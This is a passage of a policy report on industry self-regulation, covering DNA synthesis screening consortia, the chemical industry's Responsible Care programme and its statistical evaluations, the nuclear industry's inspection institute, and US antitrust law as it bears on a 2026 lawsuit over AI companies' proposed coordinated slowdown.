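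### Large firms, small firms and the 1986 framework

By the early 1980s, biotechnology companies had two trade associations in Washington. The Industrial Biotechnology Association mainly represented large, established companies before Congress and the regulators. The Association of Biotechnology Companies represented newer firms and universities, and focused on meetings and business development, according to SourceWatch's *Biotechnology Industry Organization*.

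Large firms wanted a predictable route to market. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under existing laws, so Congress did not have to pass a new one. Late that year four executives of Monsanto, a chemical company moving into modified crops, visited Vice President George Bush to ask for regulation, the New York Times reported in 2001. The visit shows that a large firm valued official approval because it could reassure farmers and shoppers. It isn't evidence that Monsanto shaped the framework, which was already out by then.

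Official approval could also keep competitors out. Henry Miller, who worked on biotechnology at the Food and Drug Administration, later accused large agricultural companies of favouring strict rules because start-ups could not afford to meet them. Miller was a fierce critic of the rules, and his charge is hard to test because a company that expected the public to distrust its food also had an honest reason to want strict rules.

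The larger firms also had reason to worry about what smaller ones might do. In early 1986 it emerged that Advanced Genetic Sciences, a small Californian company, had injected altered bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland before the EPA had allowed any outdoor test. The agency fined the company and suspended its permit. Opponents could then cite the incident against any company's field trials.

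The two associations tried to merge, but The Scientist's *Association Briefs* reported that the talks collapsed over equal representation of their members. When they tried again in January 1993, the large firms' association had 150 members and the other had 340, according to BioCentury's *Often fractious IBA, ABC to merge* (1993). With one vote per member, the large firms would have held less than a third of the votes in a joint body, even though they could pay far more towards it. This time both memberships approved the merger unanimously, according to The Scientist's *Notebook* (1993), and the Biotechnology Industry Organization began work that July. Its backers expected a single voice in Washington to be one of the main benefits. Spector's *IBA-ABC Merger To Gather Biotechs Under One Roof* reported that sceptics predicted internal quarrels, but the organisation still exists under a slightly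 different name.

### Advertising for modified crops

In April 2000 seven companies, including Monsanto, DuPont, Dow and Aventis, launched the Council for Biotechnology Information to advertise the benefits of genetically modified crops. They planned to spend about $50 million a year on the campaign.

Five months later, campaigners found an Aventis maize called StarLink in taco shells. The EPA had approved StarLink only for animal feed, because it could not rule out allergic reactions in people. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and Aventis gave up its permission to sell the seed. Federal health officials later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them.

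Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 per cent of US maize land, but the contamination hurt growers who had never planted it. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated that it lowered US maize prices by 6.8 per cent for at least a year. Advertising by the other six companies could not have prevented this, because it depended on how one member, its farmers and their grain merchants handled the crop. Joint limits on how members sold seed might have helped, but the council had not been set up for that.

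### Why DNA suppliers began to check orders

Gene synthesis firms also feared one another's mistakes. A laboratory that needs a gene can enter its sequence on a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. About 50 companies sold gene-length DNA in 2010, mostly in the United States, Germany and China, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. Most customers use the DNA for research and medicines, but a criminal might try to order part of a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By then, some suppliers were comparing orders with the DNA of known pathogens, a practice called screening.

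In June 2006 the Guardian reported that one of its journalists had bought a tiny fragment of smallpox DNA using an invented company name. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think suppliers probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could harm them all. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their checks and lobby for sensible regulation. A 2004 US law against making smallpox virus defined the virus so broadly that a supplier feared it could commit a serious crime by filling an innocent order. The consortium agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious customers, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

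### The 2009 dispute over human experts

In April 2007 five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They agreed that security was not something to compete over, and in 2008 they circulated a draft code of conduct. The code set out a procedure that many suppliers already followed. Software would compare each order with public records of known DNA. If it found a worrying match, a human expert would assess the match, and the company would investigate the customer before filling the order.

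In mid-2009 the two largest DNA suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed screening orders with software alone, without review by an expert. The software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences that the companies would keep updating. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would miss dangers not on the list. Critics objected that the proposal was weaker than what many firms already did, and the journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war". By September the two companies had withdrawn the proposal.

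This is surprising, because a cheaper standard backed by the market leaders should put pressure on everyone else's prices. The stricter standard probably survived because it was already common. Replacing it would have visibly weakened screening, and competitors, journalists and officials could have pointed that out. The US government was also about to publish guidelines, and officials from the FBI and the State Department came to the industry's meeting that November. Nobody has measured how much each factor mattered.

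The German association's code did not become the industry's standard. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that, at the November meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, GeneArt and an American supplier, Blue Heron, said their practices differed little from the code, but neither signed it. They objected to leaving technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. "It is hard to get competing companies to agree on anything," said John Mulligan of Blue Heron.

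About two weeks later GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and a protocol of their own, which large suppliers had worked out in secret meetings. It too required a human expert to review flagged orders, so DNA2.0 and GeneArt had accepted the expense they had tried to avoid a few months earlier.

The two codes were almost the same, and the remaining dispute was over who would control later changes. The association had let any interested firm help write its code, but only members of the consortium would have a say in its protocol. Smaller firms worried that the consortium would ignore their interests. The two groups fit Buchanan and colleagues' distinction between representative and controlled alliances well, and the protocol of the consortium, the controlled alliance, became the standard. In 2022,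 for example, a California law directed state universities to consider adopting the consortium's criteria when they buy DNA.

### What the consortium's members promise

The consortium has updated its protocol several times, most recently in 2024. Members agree to:

- compare every gene order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with public databanks;
- have a human expert review any match that raises concern, and then accept the order, investigate the customer further or refuse;
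- identify customers, and supply genes from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories;
- report suspicious orders to the authorities;
- keep screening records for at least eight years.

Screening counts as restraint because members spend more and ship some orders later than a firm that skips the checks. But members lose very few sales. By 2010 Blue Heron had flagged many orders and found no malicious customers. Nearly all the flagged orders were for vaccines or basic research, and the company could fill them after checking. Refusing a customer who wants to do harm also protects the supplier, which makes this promise much easier to keep than a promise to withhold a popular product.

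The protocol has become stricter over time. In January 2010 a participant at a workshop on the draft US guidelines warned that they would set a weaker standard than many firms already met, that companies wanting cheap screening would adopt it, and that their competitors would follow. The final guidelines were voluntary, and some people in the industry thought them weaker than the industry's own practice, but the consortium kept human review. The 2017 version of its protocol covered more pathogens than the guidelines did, and the 2024 version tightened the rules on sales through resellers. The consortium still exists and has not weakened its terms, so it meets two of the three tests of durability.

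It is less clear whether members do what they promised. Firms must show that they can screen to join but face no further test, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the US research consortium EBRC. The German association had planned yearly certification and was considering sending members fake orders to test their screening. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of 38 suppliers, 12 of them IGSC members, had filled disguised test orders for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus. The IGSC replied that its members had screened correctly and that suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. That is a fair objection, since the protocol allows sales to known laboratories, but it also means the test can't show how members would have treated a stranger. Interviews with 18 companies at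 about the same time found that screening methods varied between firms.

### The cost of screening and the firms outside

Software can clear most DNA orders, but experts have to review the ones it flags, and their time is expensive. As the price of DNA has steadily fallen, this review has taken up a larger share of it. If an expert needs an hour, costing $60, to clear a flagged order, the review costs 6 per cent of the price of a $1,000 order. If the same DNA later sells for $100, the review costs 60 per cent. Companies responding to a 2020 US government consultation said that falling DNA prices had made screening a much larger share of their costs. Free software has since made automatic screening cheaper, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes, but people still have to judge unclear cases. A supplier that is too cautious may also lose honest customers to one that asks fewer questions.

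The consortium's founders held more than 80 per cent of the world market for synthetic genes in 2009. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that the consortium still represented a majority of the world market in 2024, but that is too vague to show whether its share had fallen. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that smaller providers' screening was still inconsistent in 2024.

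A consortium's market share matters less for screening DNA orders than it would for lobbying, because a criminal needs only one supplier that doesn't check. A consortium with 80 per cent of sales has therefore not removed 80 per cent of the danger. Firms outside it also free ride on the trust that members' checks create. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, add another gap because customers can use them without placing an order that a supplier could check.

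### Rules in the United States and Europe

Members cannot force outsiders to screen, which helps explain why many members want a law. Governments moved slowly, and the US guidelines of 2010 and their 2023 revision were both voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that said they screened. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days.

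The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes its terms. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

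This adds the outside verification that the consortium's promise lacked, though NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money, so a supplier that sells only to them still has little reason to pay for screening. These buyers carry out an estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The policy's requirements for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

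European rules could go further. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business selling synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. In October 2026 Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024.

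In the United States, major DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation that would extend screening to the whole market. A law would cost them little because they already screen, but it would raise costs for competitors that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules could entrench large firms, which can afford compliance more easily, and suggest public standards and shared screening services to help smaller ones. But the law would also close the gap that worries security experts, and the large firms have voluntarily paid for the same checks for years. Screening bills in the Senate and House have bipartisan support but will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

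## Statistical studies of industry safety programmes: when promises changed behaviour

No outsider regularly checks whether DNA suppliers follow their screening protocol, and most voluntary programmes also lack such checks. American chemical makers are easier to study because, since 1987, their factories have had to report to the government how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Researchers can therefore compare the releases of companies that joined the industry's safety programme with those of companies that stayed out.

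### What members of Responsible Care promised

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Polls suggested that Americans who didn't live near a chemical plant made little distinction between chemical companies. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that such codes appear in industries that the public and officials consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

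In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Its roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

The codes told companies what to do but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, demanded "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had held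 back partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

### Comparing members' emissions with everyone else's

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, they weighted each chemical a factory released by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Because large plants release more than small ones, they also estimated, for each line of business and each year, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant's score was its distance above or below that norm, adjusted for how much plants in its sector varied.

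Suppose that paint factories with 200 workers normally release 1,000 weighted pounds a year, and one factory releases 1,400. A year later the norm is 800, and the factory releases 1,200. It has cut its pollution, but it is still 400 pounds above the norm, so it has not improved relative to similar factories.

The companies that joined were larger than the rest, focused more on chemicals, and had names that business students were more likely to recognise. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business, a pattern economists call adverse selection. In 2003, Lenox and Nash studied the same problem in four trade associations' programmes.

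After joining, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members on the relative measure, by about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. King and Lenox also found that non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2. One possible reason is that the programme drew campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

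The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. A member could therefore truthfully advertise large cuts, even though companies outside the programme were reducing emissions at least as fast.

### Firms choose whether to join

The main threat to these comparisons is self-selection. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their pollution regardless of the programme. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted advice, and more effective if they joined because they already planned to cut it.

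King and Lenox compared each company with itself at different times. This removes any fixed difference between members and non-members, but it relies on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. They found no statistically significant effect from the programme. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

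Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, think this leaves the question open. They also criticise a figure King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, the ratio of one year's output to the previous year's. Factories gave this ratio so inconsistently that one whose output had fallen by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own method relies on finding something that would push a company to join but wouldn't directly change pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins as a result, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If plants like this one pollute less than similar plants owned by non-members, the programme probably reduced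 their pollution.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership of the industry's Responsible Care programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

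The method has a weakness that could produce this result by itself. Dow might respond to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would raise pollution there whether or not the company had joined. The estimated increase also changed between drafts. The earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no average difference in pollution relative to output, and found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution only in some versions of the test. None of these studies found that members cut pollution faster than non-members, which is a safer conclusion than that the programme made members dirtier.

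Researchers also disagree about voluntary programmes beyond this industry. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some find such programmes quite effective, while others, "with equal conviction", find them useless or harmful.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They again used pressure from pollution regulators to account for who joined. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent.

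They also matched each member's plant with non-members' plants that had seemed equally likely to belong. This gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though that was still worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses. Both estimates could overstate the programme's effect. The larger one may include accidents prevented by equipment that companies installed to satisfy pollution regulators. The smaller one may include the effect of careful management, which matching can't account for because it mostly doesn't appear in the data.

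If both sets of results are right, members had fewer accidents but did not cut their pollution faster. A likely reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, whereas the harm from legal emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. Companies therefore have reason to follow other members' advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks.

### Protecting one another's share prices

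Responsible Care's founders wanted to repair the industry's reputation as well as its conduct. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King used share prices to test whether the programme had repaired that reputation. If an accident at one company makes investors expect boycotts or new laws for the whole industry, other companies' shares should fall too.

They found 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each one, they took the share returns of 735 companies with chemical operations over the next five days and compared them to the returns expected from the stock market's movement. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and rises by 1 per cent while the market rises by 2, it has lost 1 per cent by this measure.

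| Period | Loss to other firms in the same line of business after an average accident |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | about 0.3 per cent |
| Bhopal to the start of Responsible Care | about 1.1 per cent |
| 1990 to 2000 | negligible |

Bhopal made companies more vulnerable to one another's accidents, and this vulnerability faded after the programme began. But many other things changed around 1990. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act that year, for example, and investors may have worried less about new laws once it had passed. Barnett and King tested whether the vulnerability faded simply because memories of Bhopal did, and found no evidence of this.

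After 1990, an accident did less harm to the rest of the industry if it happened at a member's plant, a more specific result that is harder to explain by general events. But when another company had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Members were therefore paying for a benefit that went to everybody, the situation in which Olson expected firms to free ride. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a study by Lenox covering ten years, also concluded that companies took part to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry, not for a private reward. The large, well-known companies had the most to lose if the programme collapsed.

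Barnett and King think the programme worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, briefed local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies, so an accident came as less of a shock. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't measure how much members communicated. Investors may also have been reacting to real improvement, if members did have fewer accidents. But the programme protected the industry's reputation even though members didn't cut emissions any faster than other companies.

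### Outside certification

Critics had noted from the start that no independent party checked members' claims. The research on emissions seems to have helped change this. King writes in his Tuck School of Business article that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed independent certification. Barnett and King add that new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members.

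The emissions and accident studies described so far stop by 2001, so they can't show whether certification worked. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* follows the accident records of 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, comparing members with similar non-members before and after the programme required certification. This design removes steady differences between the two groups, but it can't easily separate the effect of certification from the effects of other changes to the programme in the same few years. Companies that disliked audits could also leave, which would make the remaining members look better even if no plant had changed. The value of certification is therefore unproven.

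The evidence is better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that outside auditors certify. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified American facilities obeyed environmental law better than they would have without joining, after adjusting for their past records and for the choice to join. Adjusting for the choice to join again depends on a statistical model of why facilities join. Obeying the law is also a lower standard than Responsible Care's promise to go beyond it.

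### Cutting pollution without joining anything

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory that companies restrain themselves to prevent legislation. They used membership in conservation groups to measure how easily the public in each American state could get a law passed, since people who already belong to a group are easier to organise. Toxic releases fell more in states where membership was larger, as the theory predicts.

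Self-selection can't distort this result, because the test doesn't depend on anyone joining a programme. The weak point is the measure of threat. Conservationists also complain to factories directly and press officials to enforce existing laws, and either could reduce pollution without the threat of a new law. States with many conservationists may also differ in other ways, such as wealth. And if people join conservation groups because local pollution is bad, pollution may have fallen fastest in those states because plants there had more easy reductions left to make.

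The finding fits the chemical industry's record, in which emissions fell quickly at companies both inside and outside Responsible Care. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that public pressure and greater efficiency were the main reasons for the industry's progress.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The usual example of a programme that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has also inspired proposals for a similar body for AI companies. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Share prices had fallen across the industry. The Institute's founding chairman said that each licensed company had become "a hostage of each other licensee". This idea gave the sociologist Joseph Rees the title of his 1994 book about the Institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

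The Institute sends a team to every plant, usually about every two years. Each team includes staff on loan from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches the work for a couple of weeks, then reports to the company's management and grades the plant.

The Institute doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive with a poor grade has to face peers whose own plants could close if his has an accident. The chemical association also relied on embarrassment, but it had only its members' self-assessments to use.

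A bad grade also raises a company's insurance premiums. The electricity companies own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants, and it takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. It also requires membership of the Institute, so a company that leaves risks losing its cover.

The safety programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is backed by the threat of action from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the Institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

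Rees credits the Institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but his evidence is a case study. Almost every company that ran a reactor joined at once, which avoids the problem of self-selection but leaves no outsiders for comparison. Plants might have become safer without the Institute, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience every year. The study describes in detail how inspection and peer pressure can work on a company, but it can't establish how much of the improvement they caused, so it is weaker evidence of success than the emissions studies are of failure.

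The industry was also unusual in having few companies, most of which sold electricity as regulated monopolies in their own regions and so weren't competing for customers. A company lost very little by showing a neighbour how to run a reactor more safely. Companies that sell to the same customers could give away an advantage by offering the same help.

### When conduct did change

Conduct seems to have changed most where companies that broke their word harmed themselves, sometimes without any enforcement. Barnett and King mention a study of hotels near Niagara Falls, whose owners agreed to limit development to protect the view. Nearby hotels became more likely to survive. An owner who spoiled the view would have damaged what his own guests came to see, whereas a chemical company that pollutes hurts itself only if the public finds out and blames the industry. King and Lenox point out that a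 trade association in such an industry can serve its members by changing public opinion instead of their conduct.

When companies can profit from breaking their promises, King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers or campaign groups, should detect and punish violations. Outsiders are less likely than member firms to go easy on a violator or to use a penalty to hurt a competitor. The nuclear industry had its own inspectors and a regulator ready to act on their findings, while Responsible Care had neither in the 1990s.

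Outsiders also need data to tell whether a programme works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

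## The legal record: rivals may lobby together but not freely restrain output together

The association behind Responsible Care hesitated to punish its members partly because competition law limits what rivals may do to one another. The law also restricts the agreements they may make. In the United States, rival firms can jointly ask the government for almost anything, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to make or sell less, even for safety.

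### Two ways of judging an agreement

The main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, outlaws "every" contract or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains the people who sign it, so a literal reading would forbid ordinary business. Courts therefore strike down only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In a classic example from 1711, an English court upheld a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer. The promise deprived local people of a possible second baker, but it covered a limited area and time, and few people would buy a business if the seller could reopen next door.

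Other agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the firms' reasons. Price fixing is the best-known example. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group too, because customers tend to pay more when competitors all make less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that courts "ordinarily" condemn both kinds outright. That case concerned a limit on televised college football, and the Court made an exception, reasoning that a sports league can't exist without some agreed rules. It weighed the limit under the rule of reason but still struck it down.

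The test a court applies often decides the case. When an agreement is illegal per se, a plaintiff has to prove little more than that it existed and caused a loss. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must also show that the agreement harmed competition in the market, which takes expensive economic evidence, and most plaintiffs fail.

### Asking the government together

Joint lobbying largely escapes the Sherman Act. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to campaign against the trucking industry in Pennsylvania. The firm placed articles and speeches that seemed to come from independent citizens' groups, and the campaign helped persuade the governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued. In *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads, even though they had misled the public and wanted to hurt their competitors. It reasoned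 that a government needs to know what people want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition.

*Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to requests to officials. A miners' union and large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power company, which made it hard for small mines to compete. The Court held that the request was lawful even if it was meant to eliminate competitors, but the Court did not protect a private agreement between the union and the large companies to impose the same wages on small mines.

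The two rulings protect most of the joint campaigning described so far, including the kind Yandle attributed to bootleggers. If PrizePicks had sued over the Wyoming emails, it would probably have faced the *Noerr* defence. The Federal Trade Commission could oppose a merger between DraftKings and FanDuel but could not stop them from lobbying together.

The protection does not extend to lobbying private bodies that write standards, even when governments adopt those standards. *Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a model electrical code that a private fire safety association wrote and many states adopted as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wires, proposed that the code allow its product. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled that *Noerr* did not protect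 the steel conduit makers, because the voters included firms with a financial interest in the result. It added that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgment and fair procedures. An industry that writes its own safety code must therefore be able to show that its members did not use it to exclude a rival.

Firms also lose the protection if they withhold their product to pressure the government. In 1983 lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se, although its aim was to change a law. AI companies could therefore petition Congress together for safety rules, but *Noerr* would probably not protect them if they jointly stopped work until Congress passed the rules.

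### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case on safety is the US Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to compete for work on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation and could discuss the fee only afterwards. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

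The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, hasty work that endangered the public. The trial court refused to examine whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to. The justices held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, so firms cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. They called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They made no exception for engineers, even though engineering projects often affect public safety.

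The law review article *Rethinking the Rule of Reason* considers this the ruling's main importance, because it excluded every consideration except the effect on competition. But the Court also said the society could seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun worried that the majority had left too little "elbowroom" for the professions, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*.

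A case about American car makers shows why courts distrust rivals who cooperate on safety. In the 1950s the companies agreed to share, free of charge, their patents on devices that reduced exhaust pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the devices. According to the government, the companies had told California that they could not fit one kind of device before the 1967 models, although they could have done so a year earlier.

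The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to hold back one another's work on pollution controls, to stop exchanging confidential information about it, and to license their existing patents free of charge. The settlement also barred them from making joint statements to regulators about emission standards without the regulator's permission. Because the case never went to trial, no court tested the government's account. If the account was right, cooperation delayed cleaner cars, and competition would have served the public better.

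### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the products' makers, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, in a federal court in northern California. They asked to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

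The suit relies mainly on public statements made on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies voiced agreement. The plaintiffs allege that this was an illegal deal, which Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes as a public agreement to slow AI development collectively. They argue that subscribers will get less for their money than they would have under competition. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, an article by Eastman (2026) on a conservative legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began months earlier.

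The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or for an exemption from competition law. *Noerr* protects those requests, so a challenge to them would almost certainly have failed. The plaintiffs' position also fits the argument of their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, that "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies should not control AI safety.

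News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026, eleven weeks after the filing. That is normal, since defendants usually start by asking the judge to dismiss such a suit, and the judge must separately decide whether the four can represent everyone else.

### The case for each side

The plaintiffs can argue that rivals who agree to develop products more slowly are limiting output, which is usually illegal per se. A court can infer an illegal agreement without a signed contract, from an invitation and the replies to it, and here both were public. If the companies argue that unrestrained competition in AI is too dangerous, the plaintiffs can cite *Professional Engineers*.

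The AI companies can reply that there was no agreement. Each may decide for itself to slow down and say so publicly. Saying that a slower pace would be good doesn't commit anyone to a date, a limit or a penalty. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar conduct by competitors isn't enough. Subscribers suing the AI companies would also have to show that the alleged deal kept a better product from them, which is difficult unless they can identify a model that a company delayed because of it.

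In OpenAI's reply to Amodei, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can present this as a decision to work with rivals without permission, while OpenAI can say that it meant its own safety work, which needs no permission.

The companies could also argue that AI is a special case because a disaster would harm millions of people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause for this reason. But a badly designed bridge also harms people who did not hire the engineer, and the Supreme Court still refused to make an exception. From what is publicly known, the evidence that an agreement existed seems weak, but if the plaintiffs proved one, their case that it was illegal looks strong.

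Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because a successful plaintiff receives three times the loss. Suppose a jury found that a slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $1 a month each for a year. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and the court could make any one defendant pay all of it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration.

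### Why the pause most likely to hold is the riskiest

The legal risk depends heavily on how a pause works. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers check the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The table below compares a pause ordered by law with versions of this scheme.

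| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| An auditor that each firm has hired separately | Moderate, because one firm's failed test still stops another's work | Everything depends on the auditor's access and independence |
| The firms, by formal agreement | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output | A court won't enforce an illegal agreement |
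| Congress, by statute | Very low, because firms are obeying the law | Congress has to pass it |

In the repeated game, rivals keep a promise when they can detect cheating quickly and punish it, which requires precise terms, inspection and consequences for violations. In court, the same features would help prove that the rivals had made an agreement and what it said. A vague promise is legally safer but gives nobody a standard to check a firm against. Competition law therefore pushes firms towards the kind of joint promise that, in theory, fails first.

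A lobbying alliance doesn't face this trade-off. Its members can write down their aims, publish their budgets and complain openly about a member that hasn't paid.

### How European law differs

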